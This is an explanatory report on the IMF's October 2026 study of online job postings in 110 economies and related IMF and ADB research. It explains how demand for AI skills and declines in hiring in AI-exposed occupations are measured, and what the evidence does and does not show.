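# Employer demand for AI skills in the October 2026 IMF study of job postings

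## What job postings measure and what counts as an AI skill

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world economy and lends to governments in financial trouble. In October 2026, its economists published a study of online job postings in 110 economies. They reported that employers increasingly ask for artificial intelligence (AI) skills, even as hiring falls in occupations exposed to AI, and drew conclusions about reskilling workers and digital education.

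In this report, a job posting is an advertisement for a vacancy that an employer or a job site has put online. Economists count postings to estimate hiring demand, or how many people employers want to hire. Postings are useful because they give more detail than official vacancy figures. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes its figures by country and branch of the economy, but not by skill, occupation or region, as Leythienne and Homa pointed out in *Covering gaps in job vacancy statistics using OJAs* (2025). Online ads contain that information, but it is in free text and has to be extracted.

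### From web page to data

Several studies of AI and hiring take their data from Lightcast, a private company that collects job ads. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, an earlier IMF study (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), reports that Lightcast scrapes more than 220,000 websites, including job boards and company career pages. Because one vacancy often appears on several sites, Lightcast removes duplicates in two steps. Its software first checks, while scraping a site, whether an ad is new there. It then compares the job title, company, location and other fields with those of ads from the previous 60 days. If an employer reposts an unfilled vacancy after three months, Lightcast presumably counts it as a second posting.

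This kind of cleaning discards a lot of data. Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training, runs a similar system with Eurostat. Kvetan and Branka report that Cedefop collected 60 million pages for an early release covering seven European countries and found 32 million unique vacancies. The rest included duplicates, CVs, training offers and scams.

Each remaining ad is then assigned to an occupation, usually under the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO-08), which has more than 400 groups at its finest level. Eurostat (2023) does this with a mixture of machine learning, structured vocabularies that link job titles to occupations, and "fuzzy" matching, which tolerates differences in wording. *WIH*, Eurostat's description of the system, warns that even advanced algorithms make mistakes and that the vocabularies have gaps. According to *Delivering evidence from online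 job advertisements* (Párraga Pérez, 2025), Cedefop and Eurostat have since added a large language model to improve the sorting and the extraction of skills, because ads often phrase their requirements in complicated ways. Researchers attach AI exposure scores to occupations, so an ad in the wrong occupation also gets the wrong exposure score.

Totals need particular care when compared over time because Lightcast keeps adding sources after it starts covering a country. It cautions in *Global Job Posting Start Month* that volumes can vary with the country and the reliability of the sources. A rise in postings may therefore come from a new job board in the sample. Comparing two occupations in the same country and month avoids much of this problem, provided the new source does not over-represent one of them.

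### Postings, hires and people in work

Employers fill some vacancies internally and others offline, through a notice in the window or a phone call. They also publish ads with no real opening behind them, which Kvetan and Branka call ghost vacancies. So the number of postings can be lower or higher than the number of hires.

Postings measure employment even less directly. Employment is the number of people in jobs at a given moment, while postings reflect employers' attempts to fill openings. A restaurant that fills the same waiter job three times in a year may publish three postings but employ only one waiter at a time. When workers become nervous and stop quitting, postings fall even if nobody loses a job. A drop in postings for software developers is evidence about how hard it is to get a developer job, but only indirect evidence about how many developers have work.

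In aggregate, online job postings follow official vacancy figures. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Comparing Indeed Data with Public Employment Statistics* (2024) describes a close match between online postings and official vacancy trends, including the sharp fall early in the pandemic. Lightcast reports a correlation of 0.87 over ten years between its active UK postings and the Office for National Statistics vacancy series. Both companies are checking their own products, and an OECD paper, *How well do online job postings match national sources*, is more informative. It compares Lightcast data with official sources in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and finds that the data represent regions considerably better than they represent occupations or sectors. This weakness matters for research on AI, which depends mainly on comparing occupations.

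### Who is missing

Jaumotte and colleagues acknowledge that online ads over-represent formal, urban and higher-skill work. The ads don't capture farm laborers, street vendors or small workshops that hire the owner's relatives. This distortion is moderate in rich countries but larger in poorer ones, where informal and agricultural work can make up much of employment and fewer people look for jobs online. The IMF classes only around 40 economies as advanced, so most of the 110 countries in the sample must be ones where the distortion is larger.

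Reweighting can partly correct for the difference between the mix of jobs advertised online and the mix of jobs people hold. For Brazil and South Africa, Jaumotte and colleagues weighted each broad occupation by its share of national employment instead of its share of ads. They measured "new skills", which are skills that have recently appeared in postings, whether or not they concern AI. The correction lowered the share of postings with a new skill by about 3 percentage points in Brazil and roughly 10 in South Africa, compared with an average of about 2 in the advanced economies they studied. The mix of jobs advertised online had therefore raised South Africa's unadjusted share considerably.

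But reweighting only corrects the mix of occupations. If all the bookkeepers in the data work for banks in São Paulo, giving bookkeepers their proper weight doesn't add the ones who keep accounts for village shops. Job postings can also miss the adoption of new technology in some richer economies, where firms train and promote their own staff over long careers and so can adopt it without advertising for it.

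### Detecting AI skills

An AI skill here means an ability to use or build AI systems, when a job posting asks for it. The simplest way to find AI skills is with a keyword list, where researchers choose terms such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT" and count the postings that contain any of them. Anyone can inspect the list and repeat the count. But a fixed list misses products that appear after it was compiled, and it can wrongly count a posting for a receptionist because the company calls itself "AI-driven".

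A language model can do the sorting instead. Jaumotte and colleagues started from Lightcast's catalog of more than 30,000 skills and kept only the new ones. They counted a skill as new if fewer than 1% of the US postings that listed it from 2010 to 2024 came from 2010–11. They then prompted ChatGPT 4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to label each new skill as one for developing AI, one for using it, or neither. The model was given a list of skills and didn't have to interpret whole ads. This method excludes AI skills that were already established by 2010–11, so the result counts only new AI skills. For an Asian Development Bank paper, a model classified the postings themselves and two people checked a sample, according to 林 (2026), in *IMF談亞洲徵才*.

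The distinction between using and building AI matters for education policy because an office worker can learn to draft letters with a chatbot in a short course, whereas building models usually takes years of training in programming and mathematics. Jaumotte and colleagues count work with ChatGPT or the coding assistant GitHub Copilot as use. Their development category covers skills for building and deploying models, such as Python for machine learning or PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

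Other researchers classify AI skills differently. The Asian Development Bank paper counts work with machine-learning libraries as *using* AI, so it and the IMF study could classify the same mention of PyTorch differently. The consultancy PwC has a category of "AI specialist jobs", which require advanced AI skills, and its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) includes prompt engineering (writing effective instructions for a model) among those skills, alongside machine learning. Growth rates from these sources can be compared only after checking what each one counts.

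All the methods can find only what employers write down. Employers tend to list just the critical skills and qualifications, as a filter for applicants, according to a Cedefop booklet excerpted in Job Market Monitor's *Online Job Vacancies and Skills in Europe* (2019). Many jobs may involve AI without the ad mentioning it. If using AI ever becomes as ordinary as using email, employers may stop asking for it, and measured demand would fall even though AI use was close to universal.

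### AI exposure and complementarity

AI exposure is a score for how far AI can perform the abilities or tasks an occupation needs. A high score does not mean the jobs will disappear. The IMF's usual measure comes from *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023), which built on an index by the economists Felten, Raj and Seamans.

That index starts from 10 applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, and 52 human abilities. Crowd workers scored how closely each application relates to each ability. Oral comprehension, for example, scores 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition. The sum of an ability's ten scores is its exposure to AI. An occupation's exposure is the average over all 52 abilities, weighted by how common and important each ability is in the occupation. The weights come from O*NET, a US government database of occupations.

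Pizzinelli and colleagues added complementarity, which is how far AI is likely to assist the people in an occupation instead of replacing them. They chose 11 features of working conditions from O*NET, among them face-to-face contact, responsibility for other people's health and the consequences of an error, and combined them with the amount of training the job requires. The reasoning is that societies will hesitate to leave AI unsupervised where mistakes are grave, and that long training leaves room to teach people to work with it. The averaged score, θ, runs from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons. It then reduces the exposure score:

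adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − 0.31))

An occupation with the median θ of 0.58 keeps 73% of its original score. Judges have high exposure and high complementarity because AI can do much of what their work requires, but law and custom make it likely that humans will keep making the decisions. Telemarketers have high exposure and very little complementarity because software can easily take over describing a product and recording a customer's details.

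The researchers say they chose the working conditions by their own judgment. They also expected the protection to weaken as AI becomes more accurate and people come to trust it. The underlying index is dated, since it covers "narrow" AI that finds patterns and makes predictions, and explicitly leaves out software that acts autonomously. Lee (2026) reports in *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서* that a separate IMF chapter of October 2026, on 19 Asian economies, still ranked occupations with the 2023 measure. By then, IMF economists were describing AI that could handle a day's worth of work. The measure's age may matter less than it seems to, because the scores are only meant to rank occupations against each other. That ranking can remain accurate after a general rise in AI's capability, but not if AI has advanced much faster in some occupations than in others, which is at least plausible for programming.

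Estimates of how much work is exposed to AI also vary widely with the measure used. Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, in *Gen-AI*, measured what AI could overlap with and put about 60% of jobs in advanced economies in high-exposure occupations. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used a score from the AI company Anthropic, which takes account of the tasks people have been observed giving to AI and counts automation more heavily than assistance. In Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), they found 40% of US workers in jobs with no measured exposure and fewer than 10% in jobs scoring 0.4 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

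O*NET describes American jobs, which is a further difficulty for a study of 110 economies. Pizzinelli and colleagues assume that an occupation's essential tasks are the same everywhere. *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages*, a 2025 working paper, casts doubt on that assumption. It estimates that workers in low-income countries are about 0.8 US standard deviations less exposed to AI than workers in high-income countries, largely because people in the same occupation do different tasks.

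### Relative declines and rising shares

With an exposure score for every occupation, researchers can ask whether hiring demand has changed more in the exposed ones. The standard method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in one group with the change in another. Liu, Wang and Yu, in *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, apply it to US postings before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In its simplest form:

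relative change = (ln E₁ − ln E₀) − (ln C₁ − ln C₀)

E stands for postings in exposed occupations and C for postings in the comparison group, with 0 for before and 1 for after. The natural logarithm, ln, makes the result a comparison of growth rates, so the two groups can differ in size.

In a hypothetical country, postings rise from 1,000 to 1,080 in exposed occupations and from 1,000 to 1,200 in other occupations. The formula gives ln(1.08/1.20), or about −0.105, which converts to a 10% decline even though both groups grew. The 10% is the gap between the 1,080 exposed postings and the 1,200 there would have been if the exposed group had kept pace. The result would be the same if exposed postings had fallen from 1,000 to 900 while the others stayed at 1,000, so the headline "hiring fell 10% in AI-exposed jobs" could describe either case, although the second is much worse for people looking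 for work in exposed occupations.

Reading the 10% as an effect of AI also assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. Nobody can observe this directly, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together beforehand. The test the New York Fed economists set out requires no difference in trend before ChatGPT and a lasting gap that opens at some point afterwards. Comparing occupations within the same country, industry and month, as the Asian chapter does, also removes shocks that hit a whole industry at once, but not shocks that fall mainly on exposed occupations for some other reason.

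The comparison group can also be a problem because AI may affect it. If an employer drops a posting for a copywriter and advertises for a driver instead, the copywriter's group loses one posting and the driver's group gains one, so the gap between them widens by two although total demand has not changed.

Shares of postings need the same care. In a second invented case, postings in an occupation fall from 1,000 to 900, while those asking for AI skills rise from 50 to 90. The AI share doubles from 5% to 10%, but there are only 40 more ads that ask for AI skills and 140 fewer that do not. The smaller total accounts for one percentage point of the increase, since 90 ads out of the original 1,000 would have been 9%. Demand for AI skills can therefore rise in an occupation that is becoming harder to enter. Some of the 40 additional ads may also be for jobs that haven't changed, because an employer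 can simply add a line about Copilot to an old job description.

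## The IMF study of 110 economies

The IMF's October 2026 study covers about 700 million postings. Its two main results, on AI skills and on hiring, seem to conflict. This section lacks the size of both changes, the authors' names, the years and source of the ads, the exposure measure, the definition of an AI skill, the comparison group and the study's stated limits. It is also unclear whether postings that list AI skills rose in number, as a share of all postings, or both.

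Press reports from the same weeks include similar figures from other IMF work, which do not fill these gaps. *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship* (Liu, 2026) quotes Divya Kirti, an economist in the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department, on a fall of about 10% in hiring demand where AI is more useful. According to 林, Kirti was presenting research on Asian job ads. The figure matches the one in the IMF's Asia-Pacific chapter, which used about 40 million postings from 19 economies, according to Lee.

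*Tackling AI's Labor Paradox* (Daly, 2026) gives another 10% figure, reporting that an IMF study found about 10% of jobs are higher-paying skilled jobs that did not exist before. This is probably a loose version of a result from the January study by Jaumotte and colleagues, which found that about one in ten postings in advanced economies asks for at least one new skill. That figure includes postings for existing occupations, such as an accounting job that now requires a new software package.

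### What 700 million postings add

The study's sample averages 6.4 million postings per economy, about three times the average in the Asian chapter. With that many ads, chance variation in a worldwide share is negligible. But if the economists gave each occupation a single exposure score, as the IMF usually does, the hiring result compares only 400 or so occupations, despite the 700 million ads, and a few large ones, such as software development, could drive it. Adding more countries helps little if a slump in technology spending reduces hiring of programmers in all of them at once.

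The worldwide result also depends on how the economists weighted the countries. Suppose a large economy has 90 million postings and the share asking for AI skills rises from 4% to 8%, while a small economy has 10 million and its share stays at 1%. Pooling all the ads gives a rise from 3.7% to 7.3%. Averaging the two countries gives a rise from 2.5% to 4.5%. Readers could not tell from either result that the small economy's share stayed the same. A global increase is therefore weak evidence about any one poor country, and separate results for richer and poorer economies would be more useful than the total.

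### How demand for AI skills can rise while hiring falls

Kirti explains the Asian results by saying that employers still want people in the exposed jobs, but now want "workers that can use AI to do more". On this account, both changes happen within the same occupations. For example, a company advertises for fewer programmers and expects the ones it hires to work with AI. The same could be true across the 110 economies, but the two headline results would also fit if demand for AI skills were growing mainly in occupations where hiring is holding steady.

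Breaking the overall share down by occupation helps to tell these apart:

overall AI share = sum over occupations of (occupation's share of all postings × share of its postings that ask for AI skills)

Suppose exposed occupations account for 40% of postings, and 10% of their ads ask for AI skills, compared with 1% of ads in other occupations. The overall AI share is then 4.6%. If exposed occupations later shrink to 35% of postings but 15% of their ads ask for AI skills, while other occupations stay at 1%, the overall share rises to 5.9%. It would have risen to 6.6% if the mix of occupations had not changed, so the decline in exposed occupations' share of postings offsets part of the increase.

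If AI skills are concentrated in exposed occupations, falling hiring there lowers the overall share of ads that ask for them. If the share rose anyway, employers would have to be asking for AI skills more often within at least some occupations. A rise in the number of these ads would be much weaker evidence, because newly added job boards could produce it.

The difference matters to people in exposed occupations, such as programmers. If the employers still hiring programmers want AI skills, a programmer who learns them has a better chance at one of the remaining jobs. If the demand is mostly in other occupations, the programmer may have to change occupation to benefit.

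### New career pathways

The study also connects demand for AI skills with new career pathways. These could be new kinds of jobs, or routes from shrinking occupations into growing ones. Postings are reasonable evidence of new kinds of jobs but poor evidence that people are moving between occupations, because an ad does not show who got the job or what that person did before.

Suppose banks closed 1,000 clerical vacancies and advertised 1,000 positions for people who check the output of AI systems. The postings would look like a pathway from one job to the other, even if the banks filled every new position with recent graduates or auditors from other firms. To find out whether clerks moved into the new jobs, economists would need data that follow the same people over time, such as online CVs, repeated household surveys or social insurance records.

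Postings can still show whether a move looks feasible. If ads for the new positions ask for mostly the same skills as the old clerical ads, a short course might cover the rest. But the new jobs may be in another city, or employers may require three years' experience that no clerk has. Unless the study linked its postings to worker records, its pathways are only advertised openings, and the number of people who have moved into them is unknown.

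## Two other IMF studies of job postings from 2026

Two other IMF publications from 2026 use online job postings. The January staff note by Jaumotte and colleagues links job ads in six countries to pay and local employment. Chapter 2 of the IMF's October *Regional Economic Outlook* for Asia and the Pacific tracks hiring in 19 economies as AI improved. Both help assess the 110-economy study's suggestion that demand for AI skills opens new career pathways.

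### Dating new skills

The January note uses Lightcast job ads from 2010 to 2025 for the United States, 2012 to 2024 for the United Kingdom, 2018 to 2024 for Germany, and 2021 to 2024 for Brazil, Denmark and South Africa. Only the US series goes back far enough to show when most skills first appeared, so Jaumotte and colleagues made one list of new skills from US ads and applied it to all six countries.

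To determine when a skill emerged, the economists added up the yearly shares of US ads that mentioned it, starting in 2010. The skill's year of emergence is the first year in which this running total passes 1% of the total for 2010–24. For example, if the yearly shares for a design program add up to 5 percentage points over the whole period, the program emerges in the year its running total first exceeds 0.05 points, which could be long before most employers have heard of it. Because the method uses shares instead of counts, a skill doesn't look new just because Lightcast collected fewer ads in 2010. They left out skills that appeared in fewer than 100 US ads.

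A list made from American job ads may not suit other countries. As a check, the researchers built a separate list from each country's own ads, counting skills that were absent in 2021 and appeared after 2022. These skills appeared in much the same occupations as those on the US list. The individual skills overlapped very closely with the US list in the United Kingdom, moderately in Germany and less in the other countries. A low count of new skills in Brazil may partly mean that Brazilian employers want different new skills than American employers do.

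Generative AI had the largest increase in ads of any new skill in all four advanced economies in 2024, but Germany's top ten that year also included industrial dishwashers and milling cutters, which are not new. The results for AI should contain fewer such errors, because a skill counted as an AI skill only if the language model also labeled it as one.

New skills appear in about one in twenty ads in Brazil and South Africa, compared with one in ten in the advanced economies. More than half of the new skills are in information technology, and AI makes up nearly a third of those. AI skills appeared in fewer than 1% of US ads before 2015 and in almost 5% by the first half of 2025. Of the US ads that mentioned AI skills in 2024, about half listed only skills for using AI, a quarter only skills for building it, and a quarter both. In Brazil and South Africa, fewer than 2% of ads mentioned any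 AI skill.

Only about half of the new skills spread between countries from 2021 to 2024, but those that spread did so quickly. Danish and British employers typically started asking for these skills two to four months after American employers did, and Brazilian and South African employers after eight or nine months.

### Higher pay in the ads

Ads that ask for a new skill offer about 3 to 3.4% more pay in the United States and the United Kingdom, the two countries with enough wage data. For ads that ask for four or more new skills, the premium rises to 8.5% in the United States and 15.1% in the United Kingdom. Jaumotte and colleagues compared ads from the same year, county, detailed industry and detailed occupation. They also held constant the number of skills an ad listed, since employers may list more requirements for more senior jobs.

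British ads offer about 7.5 to 8% more pay for AI skills, whether the job involves using AI or building it. American ads offer more than 8% extra for building AI but only about 2% for using it, slightly less than the 2.5% for new skills unrelated to AI.

These premiums don't measure the raise a worker would get from learning the skill. The controls listed in the note don't include the employer, so some of the premium may come from well-paying companies that also use newer tools. Two ads for software developers in the same county can also describe quite different jobs, and the job that mentions PyTorch may require more experience. The data cover only ads that state a wage, and Lightcast's wage information was patchy at first and improved as pay transparency laws spread.

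### New skills and local employment

Higher pay in individual ads doesn't tell us whether a place gains jobs. For that, Jaumotte and colleagues compared US commuting zones, which are areas where most people both live and work, between 2013 and 2023. A simple comparison would be misleading because a booming city may adopt new skills as a result of its boom. The economists therefore used a prediction of each zone's demand for new skills that local events after 2013 could not have influenced:

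predicted demand in a zone = sum over occupations of (occupation's share of local jobs in 2000 × share of that occupation's ads in California in 2013 that asked for a new skill)

They did the same with British ads from 2013. A zone with many accountants in 2000 gets a high prediction if Californian employers were already asking accountants for new skills in 2013, regardless of how the zone did afterwards. Economists call this a shift-share instrument.

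Using it, they estimated that each extra percentage point of ads asking for new skills raised average hourly wages by 2.3% and employment by 1.3%. The share rose by 3.3 points over the decade, which implies gains of about 7.6% in wages and 4.3% in employment. The estimated effect on population was 5.3%, larger than the effect on employment. So the new jobs seem to have attracted people from elsewhere, and these figures don't show that a larger share of residents found work.

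Managers, engineers and others in high-skill occupations gained most. Low-skill occupations gained too, probably because better-paid residents spend more on local services. The effects on middle-skill white-collar and blue-collar occupations were small and statistically insignificant. A similar analysis of 96 German regions from 2019 to 2023 found that wages rose by 0.9% for each extra point, while employment did not change significantly. However, it covered only four years and far fewer places.

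The method depends on the assumption that a zone's mix of occupations in 2000 affected its later growth only through new skills. This is doubtful for places like Seattle, which had many programmers in 2000 and might have boomed in the 2010s simply because the software industry did. Controls for education, age and the share of manufacturing reduce the problem but probably don't remove it.

### AI skills without job growth

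The results for AI skills are less encouraging. Jaumotte and colleagues tracked local employment before and after AI skills first appeared in an area's job ads, and compared each area with others whose ads did not yet mention AI skills. They used a form of difference-in-differences that allows AI skills to appear in different years, in several waves and in different amounts.

They found no gain in overall employment for AI skills. Using the same method, they did find a gain for new skills unrelated to AI, so the contrast between the two isn't just a result of different methods.

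The decline was clearest in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity, which make up about 30% of US employment. Five years after AI skills arrived, employment in these occupations was 6.3% lower for each percentage-point increase in the share of ads listing AI skills. The share rose by 0.57 points, which implies a shortfall of about 3.6% (6.3 × 0.57). This shortfall, like the declines in postings, is relative to other places, so a zone with a shortfall may still have gained such jobs.

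Employment did not change significantly in exposed occupations with high complementarity. In occupations with low exposure, it was 4 to 5% lower after one year and again after three, but not significantly different in the other years. Jaumotte and colleagues suggest that job losses elsewhere in the local economy may have spilled over into these occupations. The estimates could also be noisy, since the effect does not persist from year to year.

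Job ads offered a premium for AI skills, but those skills had no significant effect on local wages overall. After two to three years, pay fell modestly in occupations that were exposed to AI but had low complementarity with it. An employer can offer more for a rare skill without raising the pay of other local office workers.

The 3.6% figure is weak evidence about the effects of chatbots. The employment data end in 2023, so a five-year effect can be measured only in places where job postings asked for AI skills by 2018. Employers there wanted machine learning skills, four years before ChatGPT was released. Generative AI could have affected at most the last year of the data, and the pandemic fell in the middle of the period.

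The evidence that AI caused the shortfall is also weaker than the evidence on new skills in general, because the note describes no instrument for this part. Cities that were early to demand AI skills differ from other cities in many ways. If expensive cities began losing call centers and clerical work to cheaper ones around the time their technology firms adopted machine learning, the method would attribute the loss to AI skills. Comparing cities in the years before AI skills arrived can reveal differences that already existed, but not ones that began when those skills arrived.

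Job ads show a similar pattern. Jaumotte and colleagues cite an earlier study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, which compared US vacancies from 2019 to 2023 in places with more and fewer AI-using firms. A difference in AI adoption like the one between Boston and Portland, Oregon, was associated with 2.5% lower growth in ads for exposed occupations with low complementarity, relative to those with high complementarity. But the researchers inferred local adoption from a survey of AI use in 2016–18, so this too is mainly evidence about older AI.

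### The Asia-Pacific chapter

The Asia-Pacific chapter covers the period that the January note largely misses. Its roughly 40 million ads run to April 2026 and come from economies ranging from low-income to advanced. Lee reports that ads for more exposed and less exposed occupations rose and fell almost together until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The more exposed occupations began to fall behind in 2024–25, and the gap reached nearly 10%. The IMF economists also controlled for whether a job can be done from home. This matters because many exposed jobs are office jobs, and demand for remote work changed greatly during and after the pandemic.

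The 10% decline is relative to a comparison group, which is easy to miss in short accounts. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, IMF head Georgieva (2026) writes that demand has "declined about 10 percent in highly AI-exposed occupations", without mentioning a comparison group. According to 林, Kirti did make the comparison at the annual meetings in Bangkok, contrasting jobs such as programming with work that depends on personal relationships, such as dealing with suppliers.

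Even a real 10% fall in hiring would reduce employment only gradually. Suppose a fifth of the people in an occupation leave each year and employers used to replace them all. If employers now hire 10% fewer people and everything else stays the same, then:

shortfall in employment after t years = 10% × (1 − 0.8^t)

Employment is 2% lower after one year and 6.7% lower after five, and the reduction approaches 10% only after many more years. This may be why Georgieva reports the fall in demand but sees "no apparent impact on the job market" so far. Lee says the IMF also expects the effects to build up slowly.

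### A gap that stopped widening

Surprisingly, the chapter found that the gap stopped growing. The economists compared the gap with the length of tasks AI can complete, which the research organization METR measures by how long the tasks would take a person. According to Lee, the decline appeared when AI could handle tasks of about an hour, but did not deepen when AI could handle a day's work. The IMF concluded that AI is changing work more than eliminating it.

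That may be right, but slow adoption would produce the same pattern. METR measures what the best models can do, while hiring depends on what companies have put to use. A bank that takes two years to approve a new system will not change its hiring plans because a better model came out last month. If slow adoption is the explanation, the gap could widen again once companies catch up.

The period without further decline is also short. Kirti dated the fall to 2024–25 and the ads end in April 2026, so it is hard to tell a lasting halt from a pause. Hiring in exposed occupations has not recovered either. Lee reports the IMF's assessment that the decline has so far outweighed the new opportunities. In one of the chapter's scenarios, the effects of AI on jobs emerge all at once in the next recession.

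### Three kinds of AI skill

Kirti described three kinds of AI skill that employers want, as 林 relates:

- basic AI literacy, meaning that people understand AI and use it in everyday work
- more specialized skills, such as designing prompts and working with AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps
- the ability to combine AI with a company's own data and knowledge

These categories don't fit neatly into the January note's distinction between using and building AI. Basic literacy is clearly use, but connecting a model to a company's files could mean uploading a few documents to a chatbot, which is also use, or programming a search system, which is closer to building. Connecting a model to files also depends partly on knowing the company. For example, a claims handler may know which of an insurer's old files are unreliable, while a newly hired AI specialist would not.

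The chapter also shows that in Asia, much of the demand for AI skills comes from the occupations where hiring is falling. The headline results for 110 economies don't show whether this is the case. Lee reports that skills such as prompt design, building agents and retrieval-augmented generation (having a model look up company documents before it answers) appear more often in ads for exposed occupations, and increasingly so. This fits Kirti's explanation of the Asian results.

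It also means that some apparently new jobs may be existing jobs with new requirements. Georgieva gives prompt engineering and building AI agents as examples of new roles, but in the chapter, as Lee describes it, they are skills that employers ask for in exposed occupations.

### Why firms that want AI skills hire faster

Lee reports that only about 6% of firms in the Asian data ask for AI skills, but their hiring has grown faster than that of other firms, even within exposed occupations. The 6% is a minimum, because firms can use AI without mentioning it in an ad. Some also acquire the skills by buying another company. Jaumotte and colleagues found that US companies that had talked about labor or talent shortages before an acquisition asked for fewer new skills in their ads afterwards. The 6% can't be compared with the nearly 5% of US ads that mention AI skills, because the first is a share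 of firms and the second is a share of ads. If the 6% are mostly large employers, they could account for much more than 6% of Asian ads.

Companies that adopt new technology early were often growing already, so faster growth at companies that adopt AI doesn't show that AI caused it. When Jaumotte and colleagues matched US ads to the accounts of listed companies, those with rising demand for new skills tended to be larger, younger, more innovative, more productive and less short of finance. A young company with money to spend would probably hire faster than its rivals even if AI did not exist. Comparing firms within the same occupation rules out the possibility that AI-using firms employ more people in growing occupations, but it doesn't remove these other differences between firms.

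There may also be a statistical reason. A firm that publishes many ads has more chances to mention AI in one of them. Suppose every ad has a 2% chance of asking for an AI skill. A firm with 5 ads has about a 10% chance of being counted as wanting AI skills, while a firm with 100 ads has an 87% chance. Expanding firms publish more ads, so they would tend to be in the AI group even if AI had nothing to do with their growth. The IMF economists could avoid this by identifying the AI group first and measuring growth only afterwards.

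Even if AI does help the firms that adopt it, total employment need not rise. For example, two translation agencies might have 100 employees each. If one adopts AI, cuts its prices and grows to 120 people, while the other loses customers and shrinks to 70, there are 10 fewer jobs in total. Jaumotte and colleagues make this point about research by Aghion and others (2025), who found that French firms adopting AI were more likely to expand hiring. Job losses at competing firms could explain how AI-using firms grow while areas with high demand for AI skills gain no jobs.

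To separate these explanations, economists could compare firms that were growing at the same rate before some of them started asking for AI skills. They could learn more from a case where some firms got access to AI for reasons unrelated to their prospects. The cause may not matter much to job seekers with AI skills, since they can apply to the firms that ask for those skills, which are expanding faster. It matters more to a government that hopes to create jobs by encouraging every firm to adopt AI.

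### Few signs of movement between occupations

Lee reports that about 5% of workers in the Asian economies change occupation in a year, and that the IMF found no visible shift toward less exposed work. This is the most direct evidence on new career pathways in either publication, and it gives little support to the idea that workers are already using AI skills to leave shrinking occupations.

The 5% rate does not prove that workers are stuck. It would need to be compared with the rate before ChatGPT to show whether AI has changed anything. People already working in exposed occupations may see little reason to leave, since the decline so far is in hiring. A programmer who moves from a firm that doesn't use AI to one that does has made a real career move without changing occupation. If demand for AI skills is mostly within exposed occupations, many of the new opportunities may be moves like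 this.

The January note gives some support to the idea that new kinds of jobs are appearing. US ads with newly emerging job titles are about twice as likely as others to ask for a new skill (16.8% compared with 8.8%). But Jaumotte and colleagues found that ads with these titles don't offer higher pay and that most of them ask for no new skill, so some of the jobs may be old ones with fashionable names.

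Jaumotte and colleagues examined nearly 18 million online profiles of US workers. Of the workers who listed a new skill, 85% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 60% of those who listed only older skills. Skills for building AI are concentrated among people who studied computing, science or engineering, while skills for using AI are spread across many more fields. Learning to use AI is therefore more accessible to most office workers than learning to build it, but the premium for using AI is small in the United States.

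The lack of movement between occupations may hide what is happening to young people. A graduate who would have become a programmer in 2021 but becomes a teacher in 2026 hasn't changed occupation, so isn't counted in the 5%. Neither is a graduate who can't find a job. This is a particular concern in countries with many young people, such as India, Indonesia and the Philippines. According to Lee, the chapter warns that the jobs these countries need to create are more exposed to AI than the jobs they have now, partly because factories hire fewer people than they once did. In the Philippines, about 70% of graduates already work in jobs that don't require a degree.

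## Demand for AI skills in other job ads, freelance work and hiring experiments

Researchers outside the IMF have also found employers asking for AI skills more often, both in ordinary job ads and in freelance work. It is harder to tell whether the skills themselves raise pay or the chance of getting hired, because employers who ask for them differ from other employers in many ways. To get around this, economists in two experiments sent British employers applications with and without AI qualifications, but the two produced very different results.

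### Indeed ads in six Asia-Pacific economies

*Skills That Pay* (Adrjan, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Asian Development Bank (ADB), covers about 6 million ads on the job site Indeed from 2019 to 2024. The ads come from Australia, India, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea. Two of the five authors work for Indeed and two for the ADB. The team used GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, to classify each job description by whether the job required using AI, developing AI or neither, and to rate the digital skills required as none, basic, intermediate or advanced.

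Demand for AI skills rose sharply, particularly for using AI tools. By the end of 2024, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), almost 11% of ads for jobs with advanced digital skills asked for AI use. Among jobs with intermediate digital skills the share was nearly 2%, more than double its level when ChatGPT came out. Advanced jobs made up 13% of all ads over the period and intermediate jobs 28%, so these two groups imply that roughly 2% of all ads asked for AI use:

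0.13 × 11% + 0.28 × 2% ≈ 2%

About 70% of those ads were for advanced jobs, so an administrative assistant looking for work in these countries at the end of 2024 would rarely have seen an ad that required AI skills.

The definitions overlap, however, because advanced digital skills include working with AI as well as programming and cloud computing. The model could rate a job as advanced just because its ad mentioned AI, which would raise the AI share among advanced jobs.

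Employers may advertise more software jobs in some years than in others, so the economists measured changes in digital skills within job titles and gave each title a fixed weight based on employment. If they treated AI skills the same way, the increase reflects employers asking for AI in jobs that already existed, not just more ads for programmers. That would fit Kirti's account that employers want people in exposed jobs who can use AI.

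林 reported that two people checked a sample of the model's labels. Such checks are especially important for AI skills because so few ads require them. If 2% of ads require AI skills and the model mislabels 1% of the others, the measured share will be about 3%, and a third of the ads counted will be mislabeled. A constant error rate wouldn't create a rising trend, but the rate may not be constant, since employers now mention AI for many reasons other than requiring AI skills.

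Indeed Hiring Lab examined US job ads that mentioned AI between July 2024 and June 2025 and found that only 52% referred to building AI or using it directly. Another 14% mentioned AI in recruitment, which was the main use mentioned in ads for healthcare and service jobs. A nursing ad might warn applicants that software will screen their CVs. About a quarter of the ads didn't make clear how the employer wanted to use AI.

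In Australia, 5.8% of Indeed ads mentioned AI by the end of 2025, twice the share a year earlier. If Australian employers mention AI for the same reasons as American ones, about 3% of all ads were for people who would build or use it. Demand for AI skills probably still grew over the year, unless nearly all the new mentions were for other reasons.

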